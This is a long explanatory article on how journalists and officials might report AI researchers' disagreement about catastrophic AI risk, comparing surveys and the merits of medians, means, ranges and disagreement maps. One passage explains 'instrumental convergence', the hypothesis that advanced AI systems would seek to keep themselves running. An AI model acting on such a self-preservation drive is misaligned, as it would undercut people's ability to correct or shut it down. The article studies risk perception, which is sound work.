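# How to Report Expert Disagreement About AI Catastrophe to the Public

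## What it means to report expert disagreement about AI catastrophe

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could lead to a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Their estimates of the chance range from near zero to near certainty. Most people learn of these estimates from a news story or a government report, whose writer has to reduce hundreds of answers to a sentence or a chart. The writer can give the middle answer, give the range, or explain who holds which view and why. The choice may affect what readers believe about the danger, how much they trust experts, and what they want governments to do.

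A writer can report the same survey accurately in very different ways. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about disasters of several sizes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert (the one in the middle when the answers are put in order) gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress stays slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. One editor could accurately print "Experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050", and another could accurately print "Experts see 2% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow".

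### What surveys mean by catastrophe

Those headlines differ mainly because they describe events of very different sizes, and surveyors have no common threshold. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's study classes damage of $100 billion as only a "harm event". Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their own criteria may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than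 one million.

The best-known figure, 5%, comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It is the median answer to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means, roughly, that people survive but lose control of their future for good. Another question in the survey concerned "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and it suspects the share is low, partly because some of them wrote in other outcomes. Newspaper headlines, however, were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

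Loose wording also makes experts appear to disagree more than they do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the probability of "doom", from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that the word can mean extinction in one estimate and disempowerment in another. Some of that gap would presumably close if everyone answered the same question. Saeri and colleagues call this kind of gap artificial disagreement, and they tried to reduce it with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers over several rounds. Disagreement that remains after the last round is more likely to be a real difference of opinion.

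### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes of this size, because none has happened. People who run surveys therefore have to use a stand-in for expertise. AI Impacts invited authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that the list left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the invitation and doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

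O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, take that doubt further. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, but they reject the idea that researchers have privileged knowledge of the future, and they asked about worries and priorities instead of probabilities. AI Impacts partly agrees, and calls its own respondents' forecasts rough and inconsistent. It defends its survey on the grounds that people had often assumed nobody in the field was worried, and a survey can refute that assumption even if its median is a poor forecast. That seems right, but it supports a much more modest headline than "5% chance of extinction".

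AI experts also differ in which parts of the field they know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience and found that 63% knew, at most, the name of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running, and it is basic to the case for worry. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Reading the safety literature may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read it; one survey can't establish which. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about practical machine learning, so each side can say the other lacks relevant expertise.

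Other surveyors have questioned people outside AI research. A 2022 tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, included both subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions on many topics. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Of these, 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

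Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and answer format and to the two years that had passed. A news story that names the group ("researchers who publish at the main AI conferences") instead of just saying "experts" lets readers take into account who was asked.

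### One expert's uncertainty and many experts' disagreement

Suppose ten experts all give 10% as their best guess of the chance of AI catastrophe, and each thinks anything from 1% to 40% is plausible. They agree completely, but they are all very unsure. Now suppose five experts say 2%, five say 50%, and each is confident to within a percentage point. These experts are all sure of their estimates, but the two groups disagree sharply. Individual uncertainty is the range that a single expert thinks plausible, while the spread between experts is the distance between their estimates.

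Economists who study inflation forecasts can measure the two separately, because some surveys collect a whole probability distribution from each forecaster. The variance of all the forecasts pooled together then splits exactly into two parts:

T = W + D

The total variance, T, is the sum of W, the average variance within each forecaster's own distribution, and D, the variance of the forecasters' central estimates. All of the variance is W in the first panel of ten, and nearly all of it is D in the second. D and W can change independently, so agreement among forecasters is a poor guide to how confident each one is. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds in real forecasts that when inflation is below its target, forecasters disagree more while each stays as confident as before. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026),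 forecasters working from old information all move towards the same long-run average, so they agree more even as each has better reason to be unsure.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models and asked each for a best estimate and a 90% interval. The newer models' best estimates were closer together, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points for models released on or after March 5, 2026, compared with 5.5 for earlier ones. But the newer models also stated more uncertainty, with higher upper ends to their intervals. Kauk cautions that the outputs are not beliefs and probably echo published expert polls, so they are weak evidence about the danger. They still matter for reporting, because someone who asks a chatbot will probably get a figure near 10% and may mistake it for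 a consensus that human researchers have never reached.

The researchers who answered that question in 2023 each gave a single number, with no interval. A journalist can use those answers to report that researchers disagree, but not how unsure any of them is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study of AI-enabled cyberattacks, collected an uncertainty range from each expert and checked whether people far from the group's view also gave wider ranges, as someone aware of being an outlier might. Some did, while others may have been consistently too confident or not confident enough. Ranges are harder to interpret for extinction. An inflation forecast can eventually be compared with the actual figure, but no one will ever observe the "true" probability of a catastrophe. An interval around that probability shows roughly how far the expert thinks better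 evidence could move her estimate.

### The formats

Public reports can present expert disagreement as a median, a range or a disagreement map. The mean is the alternative to the median as a single figure. The first three examples below use Kauk's summary of the 1,321 answers to the 2023 question, and the last uses Field's survey.

| Format | What it gives | One-line example |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer when all answers stand in order; half lie at or below it | "The middle estimate is 5%." |
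| Mean | The sum of all answers divided by their number; a few high answers can pull it far above the median | "The average estimate is 16.2%." |
| Range | The low and high ends of the answers, or of a stated share of them | "The middle 90% of estimates run from 0% to 70%." |
| Disagreement map | Where the answers lie, which groups give them and which assumptions divide them | "Those who think we can always switch off a misbehaving AI tend to call catastrophic risks overstated; safety researchers mostly reject both claims." |

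A reported range needs to come with the share of answers that fall within it. The 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, from which a reader can learn only that at least one person gave each of those two answers.

The map is the least familiar format, and Field's survey is a fair model for one. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Either percentage would mislead if printed alone. Field learns more by examining which beliefs go together, and finds two clusters, one around the view of AI as a controllable tool and the other around the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. But some of the correlations between beliefs in Field's diagram are as low as 0.25, and the sample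 included only about ten safety researchers, so "two tendencies" is probably a more accurate description than "two camps".

### What paralysis would look like

The usual worry about reporting the full range of expert estimates is that it will paralyze people. If experts can't agree whether the risk is 0% or 70%, others may see no reason to form a view. Paralysis here means withholding judgment, or dropping support for any action, because experts reportedly disagree. It would show up in data, though each sign of it is easy to misread.

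The clearest sign that reading about an expert disagreement has left people unsure is a rise in "don't know" answers, compared with similar people who have not read about it. A high share of such answers proves little by itself. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll asking whether AI companies should need permission to train on people's text and images, in which 25% of the British public answered "don't know", against 5% of the researchers in their own survey. A gap like that could exist without any dispute among experts.

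Lower policy support is harder to interpret because it may reflect learning rather than paralysis. A reader who had assumed that experts put the risk at 50%, and who learns that the median is 5%, may sensibly want less drastic measures. To detect paralysis, a researcher would have to give two groups the same central figure and show only one of them the spread of estimates.

People may also pick the expert they already like. "Don't know" answers could even fall as individuals form firm opinions, but the public as a whole would be deadlocked, with each side quoting its own scientist. If this happens, seeing the same range would make worried readers more worried and relaxed readers more relaxed. An average over all readers could hide this completely, since the two shifts would cancel out.

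Identifying fatalists takes at least two survey questions, because a fatalist thinks both that the danger is high and that nothing anyone does will reduce it. A researcher who asks only about the danger will count a fatalist as concerned.

A reasoned decision to wait differs from all of this, because someone who waits for a reason can say what they are waiting for and what would end the wait. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need the option to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, and which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly looks for conditions sufficient for AI development to continue. It proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the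 risks and remedies even though it expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, so it treats disagreement as a reason to start work. People can also have reasons to delay regulation. A voter may, for example, oppose a new AI law until independent tests show that the danger is real. A poll with a single policy question would group this voter with people who have given up. Asking "What would change your mind?" would better distinguish them.

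### What surveys, experiments and polls can show

Surveys of researchers show what a particular group believes and, when repeated, how those beliefs change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists their standard weaknesses as question framing, respondent selection, and anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their answers. Even a perfect survey of researchers would measure their opinions about the danger, not the danger itself or how the public reacts to the results.

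An experiment is the best tool for measuring how a message affects readers. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions, such as one that gives a median and one that gives a range, and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. The setting is artificial, though, since participants typically read a short text once and answer immediately, without seeing competing headlines or arguing about it with family. Questioning one audience before and after an event, as at Harvard, gives weaker evidence because there is no second group to compare them with.

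Opinion polls describe the public's views at a given moment. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported a poll in which 64% of Americans chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". These results show a good deal about the public mood in October 2026, but not how many of the 64% had ever heard that AI researchers disagree, or whether hearing it would have changed their answer.

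## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In October 2023, AI Impacts ran the survey that people usually cite for AI researchers' views on catastrophe. Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and got 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. To keep the survey short, they asked only a random subset of the sample most of the questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

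### The 2023 answers

Each respondent answered one of three versions of the question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
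| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

Respondents gave higher probabilities to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and the 3.2-point difference in means is more than twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps a specific story about how a disaster happens is easier to believe than a bare mention of disaster, an effect that psychologists have found with many other topics. A headline writer can report a median twice as high by choosing the version about control.

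Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and only a fifth gave an answer in between, so not many researchers hold the median view. One in ten gave the worst outcome at least 25%.

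Few respondents were simply optimists or pessimists. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one, such as rapid growth in human flourishing. A newspaper that quotes one purely optimistic researcher and one purely pessimistic one would leave out the many who think both extremes are possible.

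### Surveys of other groups

Several other teams have put related questions to different groups. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. The 2022 forecasting tournament compared superforecasters with AI specialists. A February 2026 survey collected estimates from 59 leaders in AI safety. The table lists these beside three surveys of other kinds.

| When | Who answered | Question | Result |
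|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts in the forecasting tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians 0.38% and 3% |
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
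| Published February 2025 | 111 AI experts (Field) | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed or strongly agreed |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Median 25% |
| Published June 2026 | 272 experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Chance that each of 24 AI risks becomes catastrophic within five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

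The safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters'. Part of that gap comes from differences in the questions, since the tournament asked only about extinction before 2100. But the two groups in the tournament answered the same question and had months to read each other's arguments, and their final estimates still differed by a factor of eight. A later project brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to debate, and most of the gap between them remained.

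How people enter each group also matters. People who lead AI safety organisations mostly chose that work because they think the danger is serious, so a high median among them is unsurprising and is little evidence of what the wider field thinks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a still higher figure, a mean of 50.5%, among the self-selected audience at the Harvard event. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to forecasts that run to the end of the century. Treating any of these groups as neutral would be a mistake.

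Field's survey and Saeri's measured different things. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, which is too few for a reliable estimate of what the whole profession thinks, but Field mainly wanted to learn what divides experts. Saeri and colleagues counted harms far short of extinction as catastrophes, so an expert could accept both their panel's 10% for a given risk and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

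### How "half give at least 5%" and "3% worry most about it" can both be true

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited 99,516 authors at random. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

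The team's own public summary, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The data can't support that conclusion. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, and will almost certainly fill the next election with fake videos, may well write down fake videos. In principle, every AI researcher could give extinction a 5% chance without any of them naming it first.

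Respondents to the 2023 survey show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them, all from the sample that produced the well-known 5% figure, how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, ahead of the manipulation of public opinion (79%) and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%).

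The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories, because it counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Combining these with existential risk gives up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That total could support the claim that fear of advanced AI narrowly exceeds malicious use as the leading worry. But the answers about how people use AI can also be combined, and nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, most researchers in 2024 worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI escaping control.

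Most researchers don't put extinction first among their worries. Someone who sincerely believed it had a 5% chance of happening, and who ranked worries by expected harm, surely would, because a 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. Maybe researchers, like most people, worry about things that are likely and close, or maybe they give the 5% figure only because a survey asks for one and then forget about it. The two surveys can't settle this because they used different samples. Asking the same researchers both questions would help a great deal.

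A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues suggests that respondents' worries follow from their beliefs about the technology. Among those who think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. Hype worried 10% of those who don't think AGI is inevitable and 2% of those who do.

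### The dispute over who answered

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but about 85% of the researchers contacted did not respond. The share among all researchers contacted would be about 9% if every nonrespondent would have given less than 5%, and about 94% if every one would have given at least 5%. Because this range is so wide, the survey's credibility depends on evidence about who did not respond and why.

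AI Impacts has gathered a fair amount of evidence about who answered its survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so at most 5% quit when extinction came up. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the sample as a whole, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%.

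Such gaps distort the result only if the missing people hold different views, and mostly they don't seem to. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and gave a median of 10%, so their lower response rate would make the overall figure too low. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows a mild effect of experience in the other direction. Among respondents with more than twenty years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, ten percentage points below the whole sample. Citation counts made less difference, and the share was 56% among respondents with over 10,000 citations.

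The best evidence that alarmed respondents don't explain the median comes from people who had barely considered the subject, since they are unlikely to have filled in a survey out of alarm. AI Impacts found that among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction was again 5%. Another 10.3% of respondents had thought about it "a great deal". Even if all of them were activists who gave the highest answers, removing them would hardly change the median, because the answer at the 45th percentile is also 5%.

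That is a convincing reply to the suspicion that worried researchers took the survey in large numbers, but a less convincing one to the suspicion that researchers who find the subject silly deleted the email. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused to take part because of their opinions. It gave non-respondents to its 2024 survey a link to explain why they hadn't responded, and two of the twelve who used it said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they expected this kind of research to lead to. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that is.

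The argument also has an awkward side. If researchers who can't remember thinking about the topic give the same median as everyone else, then the 5% owes rather little to expert study of the topic. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, according to Grace and colleagues, though worry may have caused the thinking. (One table in their paper has 71% of this group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another puts the median for those who had thought more at 5% on the same question. These figures are very hard to reconcile, and the 71% is best left unquoted.)

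In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares the response rates of the two largest surveys, giving 15% for its own and 4% for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey because they counted everyone who started it, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 responses in the final analysis. Counting only completed surveys gives about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. AI Impacts had the higher response rate by any of these measures and did more to find out who had not responded, but neither team heard from most of the people it contacted. The UCL team assumes some self-selection. AI Impacts also complained that the UCL team's choice of people to survey was not transparent, but the team's March 2026 paper explains it in some detail.

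### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, the former association president who turned down the 2023 invitation, also objected to the framing, telling Scientific American that many of the questions took an existential-risk point of view and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Many researchers don't accept that assumption. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible has no good way to answer questions that assume them.

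Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives a general reply in the AI Impacts FAQ. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. Each respondent answered two of four differently worded questions about extinction-level outcomes, and the median answer to each question was 5% or 10%.

The survey's three questions about extinction do not contain the assumption that Dietterich disliked, yet they produced means of 14% to 19%, compared with 9% for the question that does. If the assumption pushed people towards predicting disaster, the question containing it should have produced the higher mean. The comparison isn't clean, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes for that question but gave a single number for each extinction question. They also reached the extinction questions near the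 end, after many had spent several minutes imagining machines that outperform people at everything. Still, Dietterich's objection seems stronger as a complaint about what the survey leaves out than as an explanation for the 5%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also complain more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities tells us very little about how diverse or uncertain their opinions are. This seems unfair about diversity, because Grace and colleagues published the whole distribution, which shows how far apart the answers are. If journalists print only the median, the fault is mostly theirs. The complaint is stronger about uncertainty, because the extinction questions collected only one number per person. The question O'Donovan's team asked has a similar weakness, since one written worry per person doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks it is.

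Another objection is that people unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when the question included example odds. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own result. A respondent whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would presumably enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. This addresses rounding, but the experiment may also show that many people have no stable estimate until they see a scale in the question. AI researchers are more comfortable with numbers than the average graduate, so the effect on them is probably smaller, though it could still be large.

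### How much of the disagreement is real

The 2023 survey assigned its three extinction questions to respondents at random, so the answers can be pooled to estimate roughly how much the wording contributes to their variation. The variance of the pooled answers is the sum of the variance between wordings and the variance within them. Based on the figures that Grace and colleagues report, these are about 3 and 557 squared percentage points, respectively. The choice among these wordings therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and people who read the same question disagreed almost as much as respondents did overall. A more drastic change, such as asking for odds, might matter far more, but this calculation doesn't test that.

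The researchers' backgrounds explain little of their disagreement. Region and amount of prior thought shift the median by four or five points, and type of employer barely shifts it, while the middle half of the answers spans at least 19 points. Non-response might move the median a little, or conceivably a lot, but it can't create disagreement among those who responded.

Some of the remaining spread must be noise. Grace and colleagues asked about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways that ought to give similar dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when they asked about machines that can do all *tasks*, but not until 2116 when they asked about all *occupations*. Switching between "by what year?" and "how likely by this year?" moved the typical answer on tasks from 17 years away to 34. People whose answers shift this easily don't have firm opinions about the date, and their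 opinions about extinction may be no firmer. Asking the same researchers again a month later would test this. If someone said 2% in October and 15% in November, her original difference from a colleague who said 15% both times would mean very little.

Some of the disagreement appears to be real. The groups in the tournament had months to settle on an answer and remained far apart. The opinions in Field's survey fall into recognisable clusters, which random guessing would not produce. Sampling and the choice of question probably explain most of the differences between the headline figures (3%, 5%, 25%) but little of the spread within any one survey. That spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people making up a number on the spot, and nobody has yet measured the proportions.

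Researchers may underestimate how much they disagree with one another. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much". Individual forecasts were spread over many decades, so some of that 44% must have misjudged their colleagues' views.

### What most researchers agree on

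The surveys do find majority views, mainly on what should be done. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, 22% were content with the current level, and 8% wanted less. The survey defined safety research broadly, including work on making AI systems easier to interpret as well as on long-term existential risk. This majority is larger than any the survey found on extinction. Researchers can share this view without agreeing on probabilities, since one who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 40% can both want more safety research.

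Grace and colleagues also showed respondents a summary of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting advanced AI to pursue what people want instead of what they literally ask for. Just over half (54%) called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. In 2023, many researchers evidently considered alignment important but not urgent.

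In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues also found majority agreement on more immediate questions. Two-thirds of researchers thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. More than 65% wanted some limit on training AI with publicly available text and images, such as permission from the creator or a right to opt out. Most also thought the technology industry has too much say over the direction of research.

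At the same time, 87% said that AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, while 9% said the risks are greater. The team cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. This fits the 2023 answers well. A typical AI researcher of those years was hopeful about AI but thought something terrible was possible and favoured more safety work.

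No pace of AI progress had majority support. Asked in 2023 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% chose the current speed, and 38% chose faster (including 16% who chose "much faster").

### Which answers predate 2026

The 2019 survey, the tournament, the AI Impacts survey, the UCL survey and Field's survey all predate the advances of 2026, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but AI systems solved problems of that kind in 2026. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by company employees, the computer scientist Dawn Song writes that AI agents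 can now find and exploit flaws in real software. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

Progress in AI hasn't always made researchers think catastrophe more likely, so we can't assume that they think so now. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the date by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median probability they gave an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the original two answered much like the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the declines.

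The 5% figure for the broad population of AI researchers is from 2023 and needs to be reported with that date. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, so newer answers to the same question may exist, but an FAQ it posted on October 31, 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". The surveys from 2026 can't replace the 2023 figure, because the 59 safety leaders are a small and unusually worried group, Saeri and colleagues asked about smaller disasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress.

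Researchers' opinions on the pace of AI development may have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but they were asked which speed of worldwide AI progress would make them most hopeful, and a person can feel hopeful about slower progress without wanting anyone to impose it. Comparing the two results also assumes that the surveys reached similar kinds of researchers. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are firmer evidence that many people inside the companies want the *option* of slowing down, though they do not show how many colleagues read the statement and decided not to sign.

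## What a median, a mean, a range and a disagreement map each show

Real surveys differ in their questions, samples and dates, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the choice of summary. This example therefore uses ten imaginary experts who all answer the same question about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Their answers are 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. A journalist could truthfully print any row of this table.

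| Summary | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Halfway between the fifth and sixth answers |
| Mean | 16.3% | The sum of the answers, 163.1, divided by ten |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 6.6% | An average on the scale of betting odds, without the zero |
| Middle half | 1% to 20% | From the middle of the lower five answers to the middle of the upper five |
| Full range | 0% to 80% | The lowest and highest answers |
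| Share at 10% or more | Four in ten | A count |

### What the single figures leave out

The median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers. If the four most worried experts changed their answers to 90%, the median would still be 5%, while the mean would rise from 16.3% to 37.3%. The mean has the opposite weakness, because one extreme answer can change it a lot. The expert who said 80% accounts for nearly half of the mean, and without her answer the mean would be 9.2%.

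People also misread medians. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, warns that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 80% is odds of 4. To pool *n* experts, multiply their odds together, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability:

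pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

For the nine experts who gave more than zero, the pooled odds are about 0.070, or 6.6%. The expert who said 0% has to be left out because the method multiplies the odds together, so a single zero would make the result zero whatever the other nine answered. But leaving him out affects the result substantially. If he meant one in a million, including him lowers the pooled figure to 2.3%, and if he meant one in a billion, to 1.1%.

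Averages of the same forecasts can also differ widely in real data. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction from the 2022 forecasting tournament, after converting them to annual risks and dropping seven exact zeros, six of them from superforecasters. The mean was 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. Over the 78 years to 2100, those rates compound to roughly 9%, 1% and 0.4%. The mean annual risk is about 22 times the geometric mean. The choice of forecaster matters far more than the choice of average, since the forecast at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the one at the 5th.

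### Whether to average experts at all

The best argument for the mean is short. Suppose a minister has no idea which of the ten experts is right, and gives each of them a one-in-ten chance. Her own probability of catastrophe is then a tenth of each expert's figure, added up:

P = (0.1 × 0%) + (0.1 × 0.1%) + … + (0.1 × 80%) = 16.3%

If a reader thinks the most worried expert might be right, it is hard to justify using the median instead of the mean, because the mean rises if that expert says 99% rather than 10%, while the median can stay the same.

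Experts may have reason to do some of this averaging themselves. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper about groups whose members can each act alone, people who disagree should ideally allow for their own fallibility and adjust towards the others' views. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from identical beliefs and all know one another's conclusions. But the paper calls the assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic, and that assumption looks especially doubtful in disagreements about AI.

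Averaging cancels out mistakes only if the experts make different ones. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that most forecasters of AI catastrophe might share biases, in which case pooling their forecasts gives a stable but wrong figure. Giving every expert equal weight also makes the result depend on who was invited. If the organisers had invited ten more sceptics who all said 0.1%, the mean would have halved to 8.2% and the median would have dropped from 5% to 0.1%.

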